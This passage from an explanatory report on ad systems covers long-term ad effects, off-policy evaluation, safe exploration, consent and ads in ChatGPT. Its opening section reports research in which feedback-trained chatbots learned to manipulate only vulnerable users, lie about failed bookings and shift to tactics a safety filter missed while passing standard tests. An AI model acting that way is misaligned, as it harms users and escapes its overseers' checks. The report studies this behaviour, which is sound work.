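Not everyone is likely to reward such behaviour, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users vulnerable. The other 98% preferred sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from background information about each user, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. In the main version, that information included hints that the vulnerable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, but the chatbot still targeted them when the team removed these hints.

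These therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, so the chatbot had no later reward to plan for. It exploited a weakness that users already had, much as delivery systems can send scams to the people who click on them. Another set of conversations, in which simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful such as smoking, comes closer to changing the user. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, but it shows that a system with a horizon of only two exchanges can learn to influence people if the reward comes quickly. In early tests with up to ten exchanges, the harm did not grow much, which the team attributes to unstable training.

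The safeguards tested had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when these made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it unexpectedly led the chatbot to switch from lying about failed bookings to trying to talk customers out of their trips, for instance by bringing up the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to detect this.

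Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also failed to detect the problem. In the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored about the same on these tests as the original. An ad platform that checks only average complaints or satisfaction could miss a similar pattern.

### What Google measured on real users

The best evidence about real people comes from Google's search ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, who worked on those ads, describe in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) how Google measured "ads blindness" and "sightedness", which are lasting falls and rises in people's tendency to click ads.

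It is difficult to measure how people learn to respond differently to ads, because the immediate effect of changing the ads is usually much larger. If Google shows a group twice as many ads, for example, the number of clicks will change at once, even if people's attitudes stay the same. To separate the two effects, Google gave one random group the new ads for about three months while another group kept the old ones, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what people had experienced before.

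A second design let Google follow the change as it happened. Each day, it randomly selected other users to see the new ads for that day only, and compared them with the group that had been seeing the new ads all along. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, so again they differed only in the ads they had seen before.

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. People clicked more after good ads and learned to ignore ads after bad ones. Across ten changes to the ad system, their willingness to click gradually settled at a new level. The change after time t roughly followed L(1 − e^(−kt)), where L is the final change and k is a learning rate that was the same in all ten cases.

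A made-up example shows why this favours fewer ads. Suppose a phone page has four ads and people click each one 1% of the time, which makes four clicks per 100 pages. If Google keeps only the best two, people might click each one 1.5% of the time, and total clicks would fall to three. But if people then learn that the ads are worth looking at, the rate might rise to 2.2% over several months, and the total to 4.4. A one-week test would therefore favour four ads, even though two would get more clicks in the long run.

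Google used these results to change its auction in 2011, giving more weight to how satisfied people were after clicking an ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, but give no revenue figures.

Their work supports one premise of the incentive argument by showing that ads change how real people respond to later ads. It also shows a company choosing ads partly for their effect on people's future clicks, as the argument describes. But the profitable change was one most users would probably welcome. People who saw bad ads stopped clicking, which gave Google a reason to show better ones.

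That protection works only if people respond to harmful ads by clicking less. In the betting example, the harmful ad makes the woman click more, so it would score well on the same long-run measure. Hohnhold and colleagues measured averages over whole groups, so a few people who came to click more because of a gambling habit would not have stood out. They also measured people's willingness to click search ads, which is not the same as what people want in life.

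Fewer ads are not always better, either. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes an experiment in which a search engine moved 17% of its most prominent ads to the side of the page for half of the users studied. Sahni and Zhang found that these users did not seem more satisfied and gradually used the search engine less, a lasting effect. This would fit Google's finding that quality matters most if the ads were useful to people searching for something to buy. Social feeds may be different, because people don't usually open them to shop. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) says that engagement and revenue often conflict there, and describes experiments designed to follow how members' behaviour changes over time.

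More recent experiments on real users come closer to testing whether ads change what people want. In the 2026 experiment that swapped people's Facebook ads, participants gradually spent less time on the site, so the choice of ads can affect habits over months. The trial registered as *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, which runs from May 2025 to May 2027, will test whether ads create intentions to buy that people would not otherwise have had, by counting the intentions to buy that each person forms in a day. Even a clear result would not show whether the ads had changed people's lasting tastes, since someone can decide to buy a coat without becoming more interested in clothes.

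Researchers could test the incentive directly by randomly assigning people to a planning system or a short-sighted one for several months, then showing both groups the same ads and checking whether their interests had diverged. They could use Google's method for this, but they would be knowingly exposing people to a system that might harm them.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to have systems optimise only for short-term results. This removes the direct incentive to change users, so a system that optimises only for the current visit never chooses the betting ad in the example. But it doesn't protect people from changes that happen as a side effect or through the selection of models, and Williams and colleagues found serious harm even when systems optimised over only one or two exchanges. A short horizon also removes good incentives. Google cut its mobile ads because it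 had measured the effects months later, and a system judged only on today's clicks would have had no incentive to do so.

Krueger and colleagues tried to stop selection from rewarding learners that change their environment. Their method, context swapping, regularly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that the benefit of any change goes to another learner. For an ad company, this would mean regularly reassigning users among the versions of its model. The method nearly eliminated the problem in the simple games, apart from some cases with small populations, but it did not work well in the simulated news service.

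Another approach lets the system plan but stops it from counting any reward gained by changing the user. Researchers call this a path-specific objective, because it excludes one causal path to the reward and leaves the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues with an approach of this kind, and discuss a related proposal to reward a system for the clicks predicted from a model of the person's existing preferences. In the betting example, the value of betting ads would then be calculated as if the woman would always click 5% of them. Showing them to her would be worth 0.05 / (1 − 0.9), or 0.5, so the system would choose the shoe ad, worth 1.0, however far ahead it planned.

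This takes away the system's reason to change her but gives it no reason to prevent change. Krueger and colleagues think that is often the better aim, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. But it is difficult to keep the model of her preferences up to date. If she becomes interested in politics on her own, a system that relies on an old model will keep showing her very little about it. If the company updates the model from her recent clicks, the new model will also include any changes the system caused. The company would have to tell those changes apart from the ones that happened independently of the system, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as an unsolved problem.

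### Is there a neutral baseline?

The penalty that Carroll and colleagues propose has the same problem, because it requires a standard for how someone's preferences would have developed without the system. They would ideally use the preferences of a person who could see and understand everything available and choose freely from it. Nobody can observe such a person, so they use random recommendations instead.

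For ads, random selection is a strange standard of neutrality, because someone who sees random ads is still influenced by whichever companies can afford to advertise. The person's initial preferences are no better, because a system designed to preserve them would count any new interest as damage. Dean and Morgenstern show that, if enough different content is available, a system can choose a mix that leaves someone's preferences almost unchanged. But keeping a 15-year-old's tastes the same until she is 25 would hardly be neutral. Carroll and colleagues accept that their standards are incomplete and will sometimes penalise harmless policies. They argue that ignoring changes in preferences is also a choice, since it treats those changes as if they did not matter.

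Critics of this approach can also argue that no neutral baseline exists. People get their preferences from parents, friends, schools and other companies' ads, so there may be no answer to what someone would want if nobody had influenced her.

That objection is a serious problem for a system that needs a baseline to calculate a penalty, but less of one for someone who wants to know what ads have done. A platform could withhold one category of ads, such as betting, from a random group of users, as Facebook already does with all ads in its main feed. If people who saw betting ads for a year gambled more than people who saw none, the ads caused the difference, whether or not life without betting ads counts as natural.

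The comparison would not show whether the change was bad, since an ad that gets someone into running changes her preferences as much as one that gets her into betting. Researchers could ask people whether they are glad of the change, but the change itself may be why they approve. For gambling, researchers could also compare the two groups' debts and how many people in each group later ask betting sites to bar them.

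## Whether a system can safely experiment on users

Most experiments on an ad platform show people ads whose effects are uncertain, but a trial that withholds betting ads from a random group of people exposes nobody to anything new.

### What exploration can cost

The most obvious cost of experimenting on users is lost revenue. If a platform gives 5% of its impressions to ads that turn out to earn $10 per thousand instead of $20, it loses 2.5% of its revenue, or about $1.6 billion a quarter for a company of Meta's size. Some users may also leave, for example by unsubscribing after several irrelevant emails.

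Exploration also gives impressions to advertisers with no track record. An upper-confidence rule favours ads with little data. A scammer who opens a new account after every ban always has a short record, so he could keep getting trial impressions that an established shop would not. Sharing information among similar ads reduces this advantage, but only if the system detects that the new ad resembles the banned ones.

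Finally, testing ads on users can harm vulnerable people. Most people would scroll past a test ad for a casino bonus, but someone who stopped gambling last month might relapse because of it. The company will notice lost revenue and lost users in its accounts, but it may record the relapse as a successful trial.

Engineers try to limit these downsides by estimating how a new policy would perform before deploying it, and by restricting how much a live system explores.

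### Estimating a new policy from old records

The main method of off-policy evaluation is importance weighting, which gives more weight to recorded choices that the new policy favours.

Suppose a bank's website has been showing seven offers at random, so each offer had a one-in-seven chance of appearing. A new policy picks a favourite offer for each visitor and shows it 90% of the time. It divides the other 10% equally among the remaining six. The weight of a visit is:

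weight = chance of this offer under the new policy / chance under the old policy

The weight is 0.9 divided by 1/7, or 6.3, if the visitor saw the offer the new policy is most likely to show, and about 0.12 if she saw another offer.

Suppose the bank has records of 7,000 visits. The favourite appeared on 1,000 of them and got 60 clicks, and the other offers appeared on 6,000 and got 180. The weighted total is 60 × 6.3 plus 180 × 0.117, or 399 clicks, so the bank can estimate a click-through rate of 5.7% without trying the new policy on anyone. This estimate is right, because a policy that gets 6% on nine visits in ten and 3% on the tenth averages 5.7%. The random policy got only 3.4%.

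The method becomes much less reliable when the bank wants to know how many times a person will click over several visits. The weights for her visits then have to be multiplied together:

estimated clicks per visitor = average of (her clicks × weight 1 × weight 2 × … × weight T)

Three visits on which she saw the favourite have a combined weight of 6.3 × 6.3 × 6.3, or about 250. The next table shows the results for 20,000 visitors who all come back the same number of times.

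| Visits per person | Weight if she saw the favourite every time | Expected number of such people | Their expected share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 2,857 | 90% |
| 2 | 40 | 408 | 81% |
| 3 | 250 | 58 | 73% |
| 5 | 9,924 | 1 | 59% |

When each visitor makes five visits, the estimate depends mostly on one person. If she clicked once, that click adds about 0.5 to the estimated clicks per visitor, which could be ten times the true number. If the records include nobody like her, the estimate will probably be far too low. The estimate is still correct on average over many imaginary sets of records, but the bank has only one set.

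Engineers can reduce the problem by weighting each click using only the visits up to that point, since a later offer can't have caused an earlier click. They can also make the new policy more random, and so more like the old one, which makes it easier to evaluate but worse at choosing offers.

### What two banks' records showed

In *Personalized Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization with Guarantees*, Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh applied these methods to offers on two banks' websites. The first bank's campaign had seven offers and about 200,000 interactions over a month, and the second's had twelve offers and 4 million interactions. Each bank assigned new visitors either to random offers or to its existing targeting for the rest of the campaign. The random group produced about 20,000 interactions at the first bank and 250,000 at the second.

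The researchers trained two policies on data from the targeted visitors. One predicted immediate clicks, and the other used fitted Q iteration to predict lifetime value. Each showed its highest-scoring offer 90% of the time. The researchers then used the random group's records to estimate how each policy would perform.

Since one estimate could be badly wrong, the researchers also calculated a lower bound, a figure that the policy's true performance should exceed with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. A company can compare this bound with its current policy's performance and adopt the new policy only if the bound is higher. The researchers tried three methods of calculating the bound.

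| Method | What it assumes | How it compared |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | Nothing about the shape of the data's distribution, so the guarantee is exact | Lowest bound |
| Student's t-test | The average is roughly normally distributed | Higher bound |
| Bootstrap, which resamples the records | Future results will be distributed like past ones | Highest bound |

The t-test subtracts a margin from the average weighted result X̂:

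lower bound = X̂ − t × σ / √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of the weighted results, n is the number of visitors, and t depends on the confidence level. In the example with 7,000 visits, the 95% lower bound is about 4.6%, so the new policy would pass against the random policy's 3.4% but fail against a current policy that got 5%.

The bootstrap's guarantee is approximate, so it can be wrong more often than its stated error rate. Theocharous and colleagues point out that medical researchers rely on it anyway. The exact method is so cautious that it may reject many policies that would have done better.

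At both banks, the short-sighted policy had better bounds for click-through rate, while the policy trained on lifetime value had better bounds for clicks per visitor. This matches the furniture-shop example, but the researchers compared the policies using only records, not tests on live customers. Only about 5% of visits were repeat visits, so the evidence about long-term effects comes from a small part of the data. *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a shorter paper on a seven-offer bank campaign, cut histories off at 20 visits because few customers came more often. Even then, the combined weight of 20 visits could in principle be nearly 10 quadrillion.

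A company that tests many policies on the same records will also approve some bad ones by luck. If 20 policies are all slightly worse than the current one and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Theocharous and colleagues guarded against this by using one group of customers to choose among versions of their policy and another to calculate the final bound.

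This kind of evaluation also depends on earlier experiments. About a tenth of the first bank's interactions were random offers to real customers. Random offers of bank accounts are fairly harmless, but a casino would have to send bonuses at random to get records of the same quality.

### A budget for exploration

Once a system is live, a company can limit how much it loses by exploring. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes a manager who will let a learning algorithm run only while its losses stay below a set limit. The paper's conservative bandit must always have earned at least 1 − α of what the company's current policy would have earned by then. If α is 10%, the bandit's total earnings must never fall more than 10% below the current policy's.

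Before each visit, the bandit finds the ad it would most like to try. It shows that ad only if:

expected clicks from visits given to the current policy + lowest plausible clicks from trial visits, including this one ≥ (1 − α) × expected clicks if the current policy had handled every visit

The bandit follows the current policy unless it can try a new ad and still expect at least 1 − α of the clicks that policy would have earned, even at the new ad's lowest plausible click rate. Suppose the current policy gets clicks on 5% of visits, α is 10%, and the bandit has so little data on a new ad that the ad's click rate could be zero. The current policy handles the first nine visits, which earn an expected 0.45 clicks. The bandit can try the new ad on the tenth, because 90% of what the current policy would have earned over ten visits is also 0.45. It can then use the new ad on one visit in ten until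 it has more data. If the lowest plausible rate for the new ad rises to 4%, the bandit can show it on up to half of all visits. At 4.5%, it can show the ad every time.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the total loss from this caution stops growing, because the bandit eventually learns enough to explore freely. In simulations with 100 options, where the current policy used the tenth best, an ordinary bandit broke the limit in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, while the conservative version never broke it.

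A more common practice is to give a small, fixed share of traffic to the new policy. Wan, Kveton and Song argue in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) that this wastes much of the experiment. Suppose the current policy shows three ads 40%, 10% and 50% of the time, and the new one would show them 10%, 40% and 50% of the time. Showing the third ad doesn't help determine which policy is better, because both use it equally. If a tenth of the traffic goes to the new policy, the ads appear 37%, 13% and 50% of the time. Wan and colleagues' method would show them 36%, 19% and 45% of the time. Each ad keeps at least 90% of its current share, so the worst possible loss is still 10%, but by their approximate measure the comparison needs about 23% fewer visits. A shorter experiment also exposes fewer people if the new policy turns out to be bad.

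### Switching only when the evidence is strong

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke argue in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) that the conservative bandit is too slow for large systems and works only with linear models. Their method trains a new policy on records from the current one and switches only when the lower bound on the new policy's performance is at least as high as the upper bound on the current policy's. It then collects data under the new policy and can repeat the process.

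With the 7,000 bank visits, the exact type of bound the method uses would put the new policy's click rate at 3.0% or more and the random policy's at 4.1% or less. These ranges overlap, so the method would keep showing random offers, even though the new policy is much better. With ten times as many visits and the same click rates, the new policy's lower bound would be 5.0% and the random policy's upper bound would be 3.6%, so the method would switch to the new policy.

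Jagerman and colleagues tested the method by turning text-classification and search-ranking data into simulated choices. The method never performed worse than the starting policy. On one search data set with very noisy clicks, an ordinary learner performed worse than the starting policy early on, and the cautious method correctly kept the starting policy. It also kept the starting policy on the two other search data sets with the same level of noise, and so missed improvements that the ordinary learner achieved.

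A version that ignored the bounds and compared only the two averages also stayed safe in every test, and often earned more. A company might still want the formal guarantee that the bounds provide, for the rare case that the tests didn't include.

### Customers who leave

Most of these methods assume that people keep coming back whatever they see. In *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*, Bastani, Harsha and colleagues looked for evidence against this assumption in an airline's emails. Over a year, the airline sent seven campaigns to members of its loyalty programme, each recommending the same destinations to everyone. For 130,510 customers, the researchers used clicks on the first five campaigns to estimate how relevant the sixth and seventh were to each person. They then tested whether the relevance of the sixth affected clicks on the seventh.

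Customers were more likely to click on the seventh email if the sixth had suited them, even after the researchers accounted for how well the seventh suited them. The effect was statistically clear but small: one extra point on the sixth email's relevance score raised the odds of a click by about 6%, from a starting rate of around 2.6%. The sixth email's relevance mattered more than the seventh's, so the score may partly reflect how much a person likes clicking on emails in general. Bastani and colleagues describe the result as suggestive. Ignoring one email also doesn't mean that a customer is close to leaving.

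In a mathematical model by Bastani and colleagues, each customer has a minimum standard, and every recommendation below it carries some chance that she leaves for good. If that chance is 10%, about 88% of customers will have left after 20 poor recommendations. A standard bandit never completely stops exploring, so it keeps making poor recommendations. Bastani and colleagues prove that, for some sets of products, it eventually loses every customer. They also prove that no algorithm can keep all customers, because it has to recommend something before it has learned what they like.

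One proposed solution is to limit in advance which products a new customer can see. The system uses what it knows about existing customers to choose a group of fairly similar products that most people would tolerate, and experiments only within that group. In simulations based on film ratings, customers stayed 1.8 times as long as under standard methods when a poor recommendation had a 10% chance of driving them away. When the chance was 1%, the restriction made little difference.

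This improvement leaves people with unusual tastes worse off. The system may never show them anything they like, and Bastani and colleagues accept that many of them will leave. Missing a film they would have liked is a minor loss, but an ad system that worked the same way might never show a disabled customer the one product designed for her needs, because too few other people would want it.

Exploration doesn't always drive people away, and in LinkedIn's test it reduced unsubscriptions. But departures are a poor measure of harm, because someone with a gambling problem may keep returning. A system that explores only where few people leave could classify that person as one of the safest to experiment on.

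### Trying out new items

New ads are the hardest case, because the old records contain no responses to them. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) requires a new policy to stay above 95% of the current policy's value with high confidence. The paper's first method met this requirement in simulations based on film ratings, but it hardly ever recommended a new film, because avoiding new films was the cautious choice without evidence that they were any good.

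The second method releases several policies one after another and lets earlier gains offset later risks. Suppose the current policy scores 100, so the threshold is 95. If the first new policy scores 105, the second only has to score 85, because the two average 95. The system can use that slack to try more new items.

In another test, the team turned a collection of Wikipedia documents into a recommendation task, in which the labels were the items and a fifth of them were treated as new. Conventional methods fell below the threshold in all 30 runs, however good the existing policy was. The next table compares the second method, with five releases, to a simple rule that follows the existing policy 95% of the time and otherwise picks a new item at random.

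| Existing policy | Method | New items shown | Value compared with existing policy | Runs below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Five releases | 10.8% | 103% | 0 of 30 |
| Poor | Simple rule | 5.0% | 99% | 0 of 30 |
| Medium | Five releases | 6.7% | 101% | 0 of 30 |
| Medium | Simple rule | 5.0% | 98% | 0 of 30 |
| Nearly optimal | Five releases | 2.4% | 97% | 2 of 30 |
| Nearly optimal | Simple rule | 5.0% | 98% | 0 of 30 |

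The paper says its method satisfies the constraint perfectly, but its results include two failures, which is within the error rate the method allows. When the existing policy was nearly optimal, the simple rule did better on all three measures. A mature ad platform may be closer to that case than to the others, because its policy has been tuned for years. The test used converted data with simulated rewards, so it can't establish how either method would perform with real users.

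### What "safe" leaves out

In all of this work, a safe policy is one unlikely to earn much less than the current policy on average. Jagerman and colleagues say they aim to protect the user's experience, but they measure that experience by total reward. This is a reasonable approximation in search, where a click usually means that someone found a useful page, but a bad one for betting ads.

Suppose a company tries a new policy on 1,000 people, ten of whom are recovering gamblers.

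| Group | Clicks, current policy | Clicks, trial policy | People who lose more than they can afford, current | The same, trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 990 other people | 495 | 490 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 recovering gamblers | 5 | 40 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 500 | 530 | 1 | 6 |

The trial policy raises clicks by 6%, and the extra clicks come from the people it harms. With enough data, those clicks would let it pass every safety test in this section.

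Averaging also lets one person's gain offset another's loss. Under a conservative bandit, a thousand people who enjoy their ads create a surplus that allows the system to risk a loss on someone else. The method of Kiyohara and colleagues also carries the surplus from one policy to the next, so people who see the second policy may get worse recommendations because the first one did well with other people.

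Another weakness of comparing a new system with the current policy is that the current policy may itself be harmful. Jagerman and colleagues assume that a company can always run its current policy "without risk". But if a betting company already sends bonuses to people in trouble, a new system can do the same amount of harm and still count as safe.

### Adding limits that protect users

None of this mathematics requires the company to count only clicks. Engineers could record a second outcome for harm, such as a request to be barred from gambling, a fraud report or a purchase that the buyer says she regrets. They would then require a high lower bound on clicks and a low upper bound on harm:

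choose the policy with the most expected clicks, provided that the upper bound on its harm rate ≤ H

LinkedIn's email system already has a limit like this, applied to unsubscriptions instead of harm. Extending it to more serious outcomes is technically simple, but collecting the data is much harder.

Serious harm is usually rare. In the example with three visits per person, only about 58 of the 20,000 histories contain the new policy's most likely choice at every visit. If one person in 1,000 suffers harm, the expected number of people harmed among those 58 is 0.06. The weighted estimate of harm will therefore probably be close to zero, whether or not the new policy is dangerous. It takes far more old records to show that a policy doesn't cause serious harm than to show that it gets more clicks.

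A live trial needs many people too. If nobody in a trial of n people suffers harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, so the company would need 3,000 people with no cases to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. By the formula used earlier for purchases, it would need about 64,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000. If the rise were real, the trial would harm about 32 extra people. Debts and requests for self-exclusion may appear months after the ads, so the company would have to follow people long after the trial ended, or use earlier warning signs such as a sudden increase in deposits.

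Limits for each person would stop the system from offsetting one user's bad experience with another's good one. Statistical guarantees don't help much, because one person's record is far too short to show how a policy affects them. If the conservative bandit's 10% limit applied to each person, someone who visited 20 times would see an ad with no proven value at most twice. That would restrict exploration considerably, but the system would still measure each person's losses in clicks.

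Limiting what people are exposed to is more practical. A platform could allow each person one ad a day from an advertiser with no track record, and none for loans or betting. It could also end a person's part in a trial if their deposits doubled within a week. These rules require the platform to label each ad's category, mark which impressions are experimental and recognise the same person on their phone and laptop. Large platforms can already do most of this. Data on customers' deposits and losses is harder for a platform to obtain, unless the betting site runs the trial itself, as DraftKings did when it tested its model on casino players.

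Companies could also exclude some people from experiments. Children and people who have asked to be barred from gambling are fairly easy to exclude if the company knows who they are. To exclude other vulnerable people, the company would have to predict who they are, which requires sensitive data and will miss some of them. If 20 people in a trial of 1,000 are at risk and a model finds 80% of them, four remain in the trial. Privacy advocates could reasonably worry that a list made to protect vulnerable people would also be useful to anyone who wanted to exploit them.

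If a company excludes vulnerable people from the trial, it learns nothing about how the new policy affects them. It would have to keep excluding them after launch, since a policy that is safe for everyone else may not be safe for them.

### Whether people should have to agree

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts nearly 700,000 people saw in their feeds, to test whether the mood of their own posts would change. The effect was tiny, but when the results appeared in 2014, many people were angry that Facebook had not asked the users for permission. The researchers had treated agreement to Facebook's data policy as consent.

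Defenders of routine experiments argue that it is inconsistent to object to a test but accept an untested change. A company can change its design for everyone without asking. The defenders consider this riskier than trying the change on half the users first, which exposes fewer people to a bad design and lets the company find out that it is bad.

They can also point out that asking for consent would spoil many experiments. People who agree to take part may differ from those who don't, and people who know what a test is about may behave differently. A large platform runs so many tests that users would soon click "yes" without reading. Much of the best evidence about harm comes from experiments that few participants knew about, such as Facebook's ad-free group and Google's tests of ads blindness.

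Critics reply that a test is comparable to an ordinary design change only if the company believes both versions are acceptable, so the comparison fails when the test is meant to find out which people will lose more money if they get a bonus. They also doubt that accepting terms of service counts as consent, because a person who has never heard of an experiment can't weigh its risks or refuse to take part. Calo has suggested that companies have experiments on consumers reviewed by boards modelled on the ethics boards that review university research.

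Critics and defenders disagree less about particular cases than about the general rule. Few critics would demand signed consent before a shop tests two button colours, and few defenders would want a company to test loan ads on people it knows are in debt. A company could skip individual consent for trivial tests, offer a lasting opt-out from ad experiments, and ask for explicit agreement before trials that involve gambling, credit or health. Research can also be done with volunteers, as in the ad-swapping experiment on Facebook, whose participants chose to install the extension. Volunteers may not be typical, but somewhat biased results may be good enough when the alternative is to expose people to a serious risk without telling them.

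Consent would give the least protection to some of the people most at risk. Someone with a gambling problem might gladly join a trial that offers free bets, and a company that wanted to protect him would have to exclude him even though he had agreed.

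## Ads in chatbots

Most ad systems have to infer what people want from what they click and buy, but chatbot users often say it outright. Meta might infer from a woman's browsing that she is pregnant, while she could tell a chatbot that she is twelve weeks pregnant, has not told her employer and can't afford a bigger flat. The chatbot can then ask her questions, and her answers may reveal more than she intended, such as how anxious she is about money.

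She is also asking for advice. If a pram maker pays the company that runs the chatbot, the company has a reason to care which prams she hears about. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a June 2026 article from the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, describes the advertiser as a second customer with "the real money". It argues that developers will shape their user base around advertisers' needs instead of designing the tool around users' needs.

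How far this happens depends on what the advertiser's money can affect.

| Arrangement | Example | What the money can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad outside the answer | ChatGPT | Which ad appears near the answer |
| Sponsored content within the answer | Chatbots built for experiments | What the chatbot recommends and how it describes it |
| Chats used to target ads on other services | Meta AI | Which ads appear later on Facebook or Instagram |

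### How ChatGPT chooses and places ads

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a "last resort" for the company, as Deda (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on logged-in American adults using its Free or low-cost Go plans. Ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, according to updates to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). They reached 31 European countries soon afterwards, according to Evertune's *Some brands are way ahead in ChatGPT advertising*. That August, OpenAI said its ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year.

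In ChatGPT, each ad normally appears below an answer, with a label and the advertiser's name. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page that the company updates, also describes a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image and disappear when the image is ready. According to the page, the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and do not influence its answers.

To choose an ad, OpenAI considers the current conversation, the ad's text and landing page, and the advertiser's bid and "context hints", which are short descriptions of what the advertiser offers, who might want it and when. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) describes the last step as a second-price auction weighted by relevance, much like the auctions on search engines and social networks.

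Context hints help ads reach people who have not asked for a product. When researchers asked ChatGPT "How can I build muscle?", it discussed protein, and an ad for HelloFresh's high-protein meals appeared underneath. Zhang and colleagues tested hints on their own ranking models, using lists of about ten ads, and found that adding hints moved an ad up by 0.6 to 1.2 places on average. Hints may affect ChatGPT's own ranking differently, but the result gives advertisers a reason to describe a customer's circumstances as well as their product. For example, a lender could write a hint about people who are short of money before payday, if OpenAI accepted both the lender and the hint.

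OpenAI does not show ads to accounts that it knows or predicts belong to under-18s, or near conversations about sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. It bans political ads, and health and financial companies must meet stricter criteria to advertise. Keeping ads away from sensitive conversations depends on software recognising them, which is harder when someone mentions a problem in passing, for example when she asks for cheap recipes because she has just gambled away her wages.

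Users can hide or report an ad, see why they received it, delete their ad data and turn off personalisation. With personalisation off, they still see ads based on the current conversation. Free users can remove all ads by paying for a higher plan, or by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation. Temporary Chats have no ads.

ChatGPT may give wrong answers about these ads. It can't see them by default, and when a reporter asked why none had appeared, it gave an explanation that an OpenAI spokesperson said was untrue, according to AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were but it was wrong*.

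### Whether ChatGPT uses past chats

Published accounts differ on whether a conversation from last month can affect today's ad. The answer seems to depend on the date, the country and the user's settings.

| Date | Account | Use of past chats |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2026 | OpenAI's launch post, covering the United States | Used to match ads, along with the current topic and past responses to ads |
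| 31 August 2026 | Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* | Not used until the user accepts an invitation to personalise ads |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's help page | May be used if personalisation and the setting for past chats and memory are on; personalised ads not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland |

Pogorelec does not name a region, but her article appeared soon after OpenAI announced the European expansion, so she was probably describing the version for new European users. In the United States, personalisation could use past chats from the start.

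### Customer lists and activity outside ChatGPT

Advertisers can also upload their own lists of email addresses and phone numbers, according to an "Audiences" screen quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Adds Audiences To ChatGPT Ads*. In October 2026 the news site 404 Media tested the system by placing two ads in ChatGPT saying that OpenAI hires people to read chats. According to a report on the test by The Insider, a Russian news outlet, OpenAI compares an uploaded list with its users' accounts, and the advertiser can show ads to the people on the list if more than 25,000 match. Advertisers can use a shorter list only to exclude people. OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes the files within a day and that advertisers can't see who matched.

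This is consistent with OpenAI's promise to keep chats from advertisers, because the personal data goes from the advertiser to OpenAI. But it is hard to reconcile with the help page's statement that ads use "information that stays within ChatGPT". The page mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" but doesn't explain that these can include a list of named customers.

At launch OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", and the 25,000-person minimum is one of them. It prevents an advertiser from singling out one person or a small group of patients, but it gives little protection to vulnerable people in large groups. A lender with 100,000 past borrowers could still target them. A dishonest advertiser could also use a short exclusion list to hide its ads from a few hundred regulators and journalists.

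OpenAI also offers advertisers a pixel, a piece of code that reports what people do on the advertiser's site. In September 2026 an independent researcher, Buchodi, reported finding a cookie that lets OpenAI recognise the same browser on ChatGPT and on sites with the pixel. Buchodi examined nearly 24,000 web addresses that the sites had reported. OpenAI's code removed search terms and similar details but left the page's path, and some paths concerned a medical condition, debt services or a legal claim. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ad tracker may know what you do after you leave* cautions that Buchodi could not verify one major part of the system. The finding also does not show that OpenAI uses these visits to choose ads. If it did, information about someone's health could reach the ad system even if ads were kept away from health conversations.

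OpenAI also advertises its own products on other platforms. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*, OpenAI told users in an email of 30 April that it shares cookie identifiers and email addresses, but not the content of chats, with advertising partners for this purpose. *Wired* found the setting for this sharing switched on for two free accounts and off for paying users.

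### Who received ads in a large test

The most detailed outside study is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa. The team created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-ups. In 127,801 conversations, the accounts received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about three ads per 100 conversations. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss the study for the Brookings Institution in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

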